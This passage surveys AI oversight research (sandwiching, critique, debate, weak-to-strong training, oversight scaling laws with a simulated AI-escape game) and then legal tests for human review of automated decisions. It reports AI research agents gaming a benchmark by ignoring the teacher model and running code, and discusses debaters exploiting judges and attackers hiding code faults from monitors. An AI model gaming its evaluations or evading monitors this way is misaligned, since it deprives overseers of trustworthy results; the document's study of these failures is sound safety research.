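To test an oversight method, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the overseer does not. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a task at which an AI model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model to answer as well as they can without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with the experts'. For example, people with no medical training could use a chatbot to answer questions about drug interactions, and pharmacists could mark their answers.

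In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read, with help from a chat assistant that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses, by contrast, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One possible reason for the difference is that these participants could question the assistant, whereas most people in the experiments in the meta-analyses only received a recommendation.

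Sandwiching measures how well people oversee a model, and it can be combined with any of the methods below. But it needs experts who are better than the model, or at least an answer key, and for the most capable systems there may be neither. Nobody had told Bowman's assistant to mislead people, so the result may not hold for a system that misleads them.

### Critique

A simple way to help an overseer is to have a model list the flaws in an answer. The overseer checks each alleged flaw and then accepts, rejects or rates the answer. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI by William Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked alone. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues tested a model that criticises computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.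 People who worked with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone. When most answers are right, a reviewer who acts on even a few false alarms can spoil enough right answers to cancel the benefit of the extra errors she catches.

Critique can also supply a training signal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak model judges a stronger model's answer to a problem after seeing a critic's argument, and the verdict becomes the stronger model's reward. The method fails if the critic misses the flaw or the judge cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one. Another model could then challenge the criticism, and the critic could reply, which leads to debate.

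### Debate

In debate, two equally capable models answer the same question and take turns arguing. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Since one model wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The developer trains both models on the judge's verdicts. After training, people can use the models' answers without holding a debate every time.

The judge does not have to evaluate the whole argument. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has time to test whether one number is prime, but not to test them all. Alice has to split her total, and says that there are 95 primes in the lower half and 74 in the upper half. The judge checks that these add up to 169. The other model, Bob, disputes the upper half, so Alice has to split that total too. After about ten rounds they are arguing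 about a single number, such as 893, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that 893 is 19 × 47, and Bob wins. Forty rounds would be enough for a trillion numbers.

Debate can narrow less tidy questions in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine two models debating a large change to a program. One claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the other defends the function by tracing each step. The dispute narrows to what a library function does, and then to which version of the library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

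Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to show how powerful this could be. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model supplies an answer that H only has to check, they can settle the questions in NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice can win if

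∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE. That class contains all the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

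The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. With real judges, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

In a small debate experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. Debate may therefore work much better if the rules prevent a debater from changing its answer.

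### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this obfuscated-arguments problem with prime numbers. Suppose a number, like the RSA numbers, is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime. One debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The other, Bob, knows one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which.

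The problem also arose when Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. A judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments may also be long. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) showed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win with polynomial computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. But for a large program, the written argument would have to justify every part of the code, which removes much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

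The 2025 paper proposes prover-estimator debate instead. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each claim is and does not have to find the false one. Alice picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to judge directly. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large.

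Suppose Alice's argument has four parts, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 75 per cent probability of being true and concludes that the argument fails. If Alice picks a part and says that 75 per cent is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points the other time, so her average gain is zero. She therefore gets no advantage from a flaw that neither debater can locate. The full protocol works on the same principle but spreads the rewards over several rounds.

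Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can also win if she can answer all her smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

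Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study causes at most a 4 per cent doubt about the claim. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100, so the same doubt about each step could cause total doubt about its conclusion. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer. This is a safe way to fail, but it could exclude many long chains of reasoning.

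The protocol has other limits. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four parts and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide her argument into very few parts at a time. Three researchers who later joined as authors also found that the theorem was wrong under its original definition of stability, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The theorem still concerns idealised debaters and does not show that real models would learn these strategies in training.

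### Experiments with debate

The best-known experiment, reported in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gave the debaters an advantage by hiding the evidence from the judge. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments and any quotations that a tool had matched to the story, but not the story itself. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

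Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent. Making the models more persuasive made debate judges more accurate and consultancy judges less accurate. A persuasive model that argues for a false answer seems to be much less dangerous if an equally persuasive model can argue against it.

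Short debates between people had failed to help judges with such questions, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported success with longer debates in which debaters quoted the text and the judge could take part.

In all these experiments the judge lacked information. Someone who oversees a more capable system may have all the information and still not follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But compared with having the judge answer the questions alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the source text, and it made little or no difference on the other tasks.

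Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. A consultant was as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices in debate.

Judges also bring their own beliefs, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out that researchers had rarely studied how these affect oversight methods. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several models. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Someone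 guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Judge and method | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

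People improved significantly after a debate but were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Consultancy did not help, but the debate and consultancy groups' final scores differed by only about nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people in each group. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be chance, unlike the fall for Gemma.

Voting raised people's accuracy further, but discussing the debate with others afterwards added almost nothing. People were also more accurate when they were confident. Individual judges who had read a debate were right 61 per cent of the time overall. They were at least 85 per cent confident in 28 per cent of cases, and were right in 75 per cent of those. An organisation could therefore accept the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere, if it can tolerate one error in every four judgments it accepts.

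Other recent evidence casts doubt on the claim that lying is harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people of false answers as easily as true ones when people were unsure to begin with. False arguments did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. People are most likely to ask an AI about things they are unsure of. The study had no opposing model, so the result counts against consultancy more than against debate.

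Debate is meant to be used in training, where models learn from the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies of such training. In one, training with a weaker model as the judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI's ratings.

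### Weak-to-strong training

The methods described so far try to improve the overseer's judgments. Weak-to-strong training uses those judgments even though they will be poor, and relies on the stronger model learning more from them than the overseer knows. This is possible because a strong model may already be able to do the task and need only to be shown which task people want done.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models in both roles. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a large model on those labels. To see how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. The measure of success is the share of the gap between the weak model and this ceiling that the large model closes:

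performance gap recovered = (trained − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75 per cent of the time, and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the score is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the large model did no better than the weak one. The score does not show how often the large model is wrong, which in this example is a quarter of the time. Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the score.

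When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. With a different training method, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this method reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers train models in practice.

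Burns and colleagues warn that their test may be too easy. The large model was trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of people doing such tasks well, but training data may not include examples of superhuman skills. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's mistakes.

A poor enough teacher also limits the student. In image experiments, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that training the student for too long makes it copy the teacher's errors.

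In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared human researchers with AI agents on this problem, using two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding without redesign.

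The researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and saw no clear improvement, though they made only one early attempt. The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They could check the agents' work partly because they measured success as a single number on questions with known answers. Much other AI safety research has no such measure.

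### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI judge is useful only if it notices errors made by the model it checks. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first, whether it comes from an AI judge or from a second person verifying a face match. If a model and its judge fail on the same ten questions out of 100, the judge may approve all ten wrong answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more similar models' answers and mistakes are than their accuracy would predict. This adjustment is needed because two accurate models will often agree just by both being right. Model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. In weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, the stronger model gained more when the two knew different things. More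 capable models also made more similar mistakes.

Better models may therefore check one another less reliably than their accuracy suggests. For instance, at the software company where AI came to review 84 per cent of proposed changes, a reviewing model might miss the same bugs that a similar model tends to write.

Using several judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. The accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 changed from 51 to 48 per cent, which could be chance. Mixed panels, drawn from five models with different invented backgrounds, improved from 58 to 64 per cent. A judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one in panels of copies, but gave up a wrong answer more often in mixed panels.

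These experiments deliberately gave many of the judges false beliefs, so the percentages do not show how accurate such panels would normally be. The results still suggest that an organisation should measure how often its judges make the same mistakes before it pays for more judges.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Even a judge with different weaknesses will struggle against a system that is far more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They give each a rating for that game on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The overseer's chance of success is

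1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O) ÷ 400))

where O is the overseer's rating and S is the system's. Equal ratings give 50 per cent. If the system is 200 points ahead, the overseer succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and at 400 points about 9 per cent.

A model's rating in a particular game rises with its general ability once the model is good enough to play, and stops rising when it plays perfectly. Between those points, the rate of increase differs between games and between the two roles.

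Engels and colleagues had language models play four games: finding the traitor in a group, judging a debate, spotting deliberately hidden faults in code, and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. More capable overseers did better in all four, but the relative effect of each side's capability varied. More capable judges chose the right side of the debate more often, while more capable debaters were not much better at persuading the judge. In the code game, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot.

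A chain of overseers might bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the system is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game gives an overseer of equal ability a 300-point advantage. With a single step, the system is still 300 points ahead after counting that advantage, and the overseer succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With three steps of 200 points, each overseer is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64 per cent of the time, so all three succeed 26 per cent of the time. Without the built-in advantage, dividing the gap into steps would make failure more likely.

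The results for large gaps are discouraging. When the models' general abilities differ by 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight with the best number of steps succeeds roughly 10 to 14 per cent of the time in three of the games. The rate for debate is about 52 per cent, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

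These estimates come from simplified games with models that are now old, and the "attackers" were only playing a part as instructed. The formula for a chain also assumes that the steps are independent. If an early overseer approves a model with a hidden flaw, that model may approve others with the same flaw, and the real chance of success would be lower than the formula gives.

### What a person can check

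These experiments suggest that what a person can check depends partly on how they check it. Khan's judges could not read the story in any condition, yet their accuracy ranged from 60 to 88 per cent depending on the help they had. A claim that people cannot judge some kind of output may therefore hold for reviewers who see only the answer but not for those who also hear two models argue about it.

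An organisation can measure checking ability if it has cases with known answers. To avoid overstating its results, it could follow the method of Chatrath and colleagues, who used one set of cases to choose a rule for sending an AI agent's answers to a clinician, froze the rule, and then tested it on other cases. They aimed for 76 per cent of final answers to be right, using systems that got about 73 per cent right alone. A test like this, or a sandwiching experiment, measures how a particular combination of people, system and protocol performs. Where nobody knows the right answers, as with the research proposals in *TASTE*, it can measure only how often the reviewers agree.

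An update to the system can make the result out of date, as with an inspector's test of recruiters. The Elo formula gives the size of the change. An overseer who succeeds 75 per cent of the time is rated about 190 points above the system. If the system's rating in that game rises by 200 points and hers stays the same, her success rate falls to 49 per cent.

A good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Debate helped judges much more when they could not see a text than when they could not follow the reasoning. The best weak-to-strong training method the AI agents found recovered twice as much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models in mathematics as in coding.

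## How the legal tests could be rewritten

If oversight that works on one task can fail on the next, a law that relies on it needs evidence about the particular reviewers, system and task. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that a stop button exists and that the staff have had training. Or researchers could watch the staff at work and measure how often they notice and correct errors. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor using it may approve oversight that doesn't work. The experiment costs much more, and its results may apply only to the workplace studied. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods.

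A lawmaker also has to decide what the oversight should achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists three aims, each more demanding than the last: handing control to a person, detecting errors, and synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Few of the reviewers in the experiments reached synergy. Error detection is a more realistic legal minimum, and most of the proposals below are ways to prove that reviewers can detect errors or to do without their error detection.

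### Measured review

The law could treat a review as real only if the reviewers catch a minimum share of errors. A tester could measure this by planting outputs known to be wrong among a reviewer's ordinary cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planted errors where natural ones are too rare to measure. They propose this for organisations assessing themselves, so making it a legal condition would go further than their proposal.

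A reviewer with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would have about a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of catching all of 29 planted errors, and a reviewer with a lower rate would have a smaller chance. Catching all 29 therefore supports a rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. NASA also uses 29 flawed specimens in one of its standard tests of methods for finding cracks in spacecraft parts. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Forsyth, Suits and colleagues, 2023) gives the agency's requirement as 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence.

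A test that allows no misses will fail many good reviewers. Larger tests can allow a few misses and still be just as hard for a reviewer whose true rate is only 90 per cent:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

A legislature could also choose a lower minimum, such as 50 per cent. Catching five errors out of five is enough to support a rate above that. Even a 50 per cent minimum would be demanding, since the doctors who reviewed CORA's answers caught 34 per cent of its errors.

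A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 29 errors, so the test must include correct outputs too. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, she does more good than harm only if she changes fewer than about 1.8 per cent of the correct outputs. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, she would have to review 162 correct outputs and change none of them. In Gan and Gan's model, a team that catches 50 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can catch 79 per cent by accepting a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, without becoming more skilled. A law that set only a detection rate would encourage reviewers to meet it by raising more false alarms.

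US law already requires yearly tests for people who read Pap smears, the slides that laboratories use to look for cervical cancer. Under federal regulations (eCFR), each reader must score at least 90 per cent on a ten-slide test. Anyone who fails must retake it within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the reader and re-examine every slide she reads until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop reading slides until she has completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another test.

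A test of ten slides can't prove much, because if all the slides counted equally, a reader who is right about 80 per cent of slides would pass more than a third of the time. But the checks sensibly become stricter as evidence against a reader mounts. Related rules limit readers to 100 slides in 24 hours, a kind of workload limit that the oversight laws lack.

Airports plant errors in real work by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. The UK regulates this for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, the contractor that manages the images. Planting also helps officers notice threats by making them less rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. The measured detection rate should therefore hold only while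 the planting continues.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models quickly found them. Making harder ones required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a key measure. The US aviation regulator had the same concern about its X-ray images. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*, planned to compare officers' performance on planted and real threats.

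A reviewer's detection rate could be much higher for planted errors than for real ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a system's real errors are of the kind that testers plant, and a reviewer catches 95 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the rest. Her overall detection rate for real errors is 65 per cent, although she has a fair chance of catching nearly all the planted errors in a test. Testers can reduce this gap by copying mistakes that the system has actually made. But they can copy only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered, so a good result can't fully show how well she would catch the kinds that nobody has noticed.

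Employers could also game the test by giving planted cases to their best reviewer or allowing more time for them. CMS, the agency that oversees US laboratories, forbids similar tricks in its *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*. A laboratory must treat test samples the way it treats patients' samples, test them the same number of times, and never send them to another laboratory. Retakes also need a limit, because a reviewer who catches exactly 90 per cent of errors has only a 4.7 per cent chance of passing the 29-error test once, but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If a developer trains its system to avoid the planted kinds of error, the remaining errors will be of other kinds, so the tester has to keep finding new kinds to plant.

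The test can also be slow. A recruiter who receives one planted error every two working days needs almost three months to receive 29. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining an officer's data to get a large enough sample.

### Sampling instead of reading everything

Courts already let lawyers leave most documents unread in large American lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions for the relevant ones. Lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read only those it ranks highly. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal judge in New York approved the use of such software.

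Sampling shows roughly how much the software missed. If it excludes a million documents and a lawyer finds 10 relevant ones in a random sample of 2,000, about 5,000 relevant documents probably remain among those excluded. If the lawyers had already found 20,000, the search found about 80 per cent of the total. A court in Chicago adopted a protocol of this kind in 2018, in a price-fixing case about chicken. A lawyer checked 3,000 documents without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified them. Under the protocol, finding 70 to 80 per cent of the relevant documents was consistent with an adequate search.

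The same method could replace some item-by-item review of automated decisions, though applying it to data protection or product law is an inference from litigation practice. The insurer whose system decides 600 claims a day would need 1,000 hours to check a month's 12,000 claims properly, but only 25 hours to check a random sample of 300. If none is wrong, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below about 1 per cent. If three are wrong, that upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent.

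Even an error rate of 1 per cent means 120 wrong decisions a month, and sampling helps the people affected only if they are in the sample. It can also miss a small group. If 60 of the 12,000 claimants have an unusual policy and the system gets every one of them wrong, there is a 22 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them. A regulator could require separate samples for groups at particular risk, which costs more, and everyone would still need a way to challenge a wrong decision.

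Sampling also requires someone to know the right answer. In litigation, the court in effect accepts a lawyer's judgment of what is relevant, even though lawyers often disagree. An insurer can check a claim against the policy and the receipts. A lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it could find out by lending to a small random sample of them. No such experiment can show whether a punishment was just or an airstrike was proportionate.

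The result goes out of date when the system or its cases change. NASA is cautious about this even with physical parts. *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, reports that inspections add cost and delay, which has led to questions about whether NASA can drop some of them without raising risk.

### Accepting a certificate in place of a reviewer

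When an output comes with a checkable certificate, the law could let a trusted procedure verify the certificate, so that people would need to review only the claim being proved. Aviation regulators already do something similar. A 2011 supplement to the main standard for flight software lets manufacturers use mathematical proof in place of some tests.

Extending this to the oversight laws is an inference from how proof checkers work. Bauer comes close by exempting exact, rule-based checks from his argument about failing oversight, but he doesn't propose a legal rule. Blycha and colleagues make a related proposal for AI agents. Each agent would have a registered owner, and software would compare the agent's actions with machine-readable legal terms in real time.

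Writing an exact statement of what the software must do is the expensive part. A bank could reasonably pay to do this for its payment system, which repeats the same operation millions of times, but hardly for a single loan.

A more serious difficulty is that a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. The law could require someone outside the project to approve the statement and test it against cases it should reject. For the payment software, one such case is paying €80 from an account that holds €50. If the statement allows this, the bank knows the statement is wrong before anyone relies on the proof. Such tests can't find every mistake, but they are much easier than reading the proof.

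A certificate also covers only what follows from the recorded facts. A proof that software applied an income limit correctly doesn't show that the applicant's recorded income is right, so a person still needs a way to correct it.

### AI assistants and their independence

A second AI system could search for errors and point them out to a human reviewer. Critique and debate have helped people judge answers in some experiments, but those experiments didn't test legal reviewers, so a legal rule based on them would also rest on inference.

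The law would need to guard against omissions by the AI assistant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted review of payments in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of other cases. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Combined review depended less on the AI's quality because people could still find errors it missed. A law that allows AI assistance could therefore reasonably require reviewers to check some unflagged cases at random.

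Financial auditing offers a model for independent review. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from both keeping a listed company's books and auditing them. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes what an outside AI reviewer can contribute. Researchers used an AI agent to produce an experiment with planted defects, then had an agent from another vendor review the work. The second agent found faults that undermined several of the researchers' claims, and the researchers accepted all its findings.

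Using an assistant from a different vendor may not be enough, though. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different errors, whereas Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar ones. A regulator can test how many of a particular system's known errors the assistant catches, without settling which pattern is typical. If an assistant catches 80 per cent of errors in general, but only 30 per cent of those made by a system built on the same underlying model, the legal test should use the 30 per cent figure for that system.

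Shared mistakes also weaken the contracts that Bauer proposes, in which a provider pays if its oversight fails, because shared failures are harder for the client to prove. If shared mistakes cut the client's chance of proving a €100,000 loss from 50 to 30 per cent, the promised payment has to rise from €200,000 to about €333,000 to cover the loss on average.

Reviewers who rely on an automated checker may lose the ability to work without it. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped practising. With a poorer checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. These numbers come from a model, but there is some real-world evidence of the same problem. In one observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI,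 the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI assistance was introduced, though other changes might explain part of the fall.

To keep reactor operators in practice, American nuclear regulation requires them to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and to pass an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest that human checkers should similarly do a minimum amount of unaided work and take a regular unaided test. Both take time that the assistant would have saved. In their illustration, a requirement to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails raises costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker and not at all for those with poorer ones.

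Retraining people after the assistant fails may be too late. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to help, they need to start with about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum, on Gan and Gan's scale.

### Review that loosens in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after they are made through the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

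The legal basis for Nolla's pilot is a temporary exemption from state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and isn't an endorsement of the product. The department has described such arrangements as a way to gather evidence before the state permanently changes its laws. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

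An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fortune (2026) quoted John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, who objected that clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. He argued that medicine also requires judgment, context and accountability.

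His concern has some statistical support. If doctors find no error in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes cause little harm. But if a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that it harms none of the first 500.

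The number of patients is therefore a poor reason by itself to loosen review. Another Utah pilot ties its progress to how often doctors agree with the AI. DevStyler reports that they must agree on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 renewals and on 99 per cent of the next 1,000. A high agreement rate can still mislead, because doctors who see the AI's answer first may accept it out of automation bias. Having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, or planting a few wrong answers, would show whether they are judging the cases themselves.

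Review should also become stricter again when results worsen, as it does for people who read Pap smears. Factory inspectors commonly switch to tighter sampling when two out of five consecutive batches fail. A legal test could return the system to full review after a serious error or a major software update. The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate rises to 5 per cent, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one error in the first week.

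### No use where no check works

The law could forbid a use if reviewers can't catch the errors, nobody can measure the error rate, and no certificate is possible. Green's demand for evidence before use would have a similar effect on public agencies. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes ruling out uses that fail minimum rights standards before comparing the remaining options on performance and other criteria, so high accuracy couldn't make up for violating someone's basic rights. Medicines law already puts the burden of proof on the company, which generally can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and works.

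A ban could lead to more deaths if the banned system would have done better than people. It might also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, since nobody can verify whether a judge's sentence was just or whether a manager hired the best candidate.

Software can repeat one mistake in every case it handles, whereas judges make different mistakes and can correct each other on appeal. But this difference doesn't justify banning everything that nobody can check. A long-range population forecast, for example, does little harm if planners treat it as uncertain. The ban makes most sense where a mistake would be serious and irreversible and the only safeguard is a reviewer who can't check the work. For other cases, Gan and Gan mention milder options, such as delaying a decision until an independent expert is available or suspending the service while the usual check is unavailable.

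### What should change in each area of law

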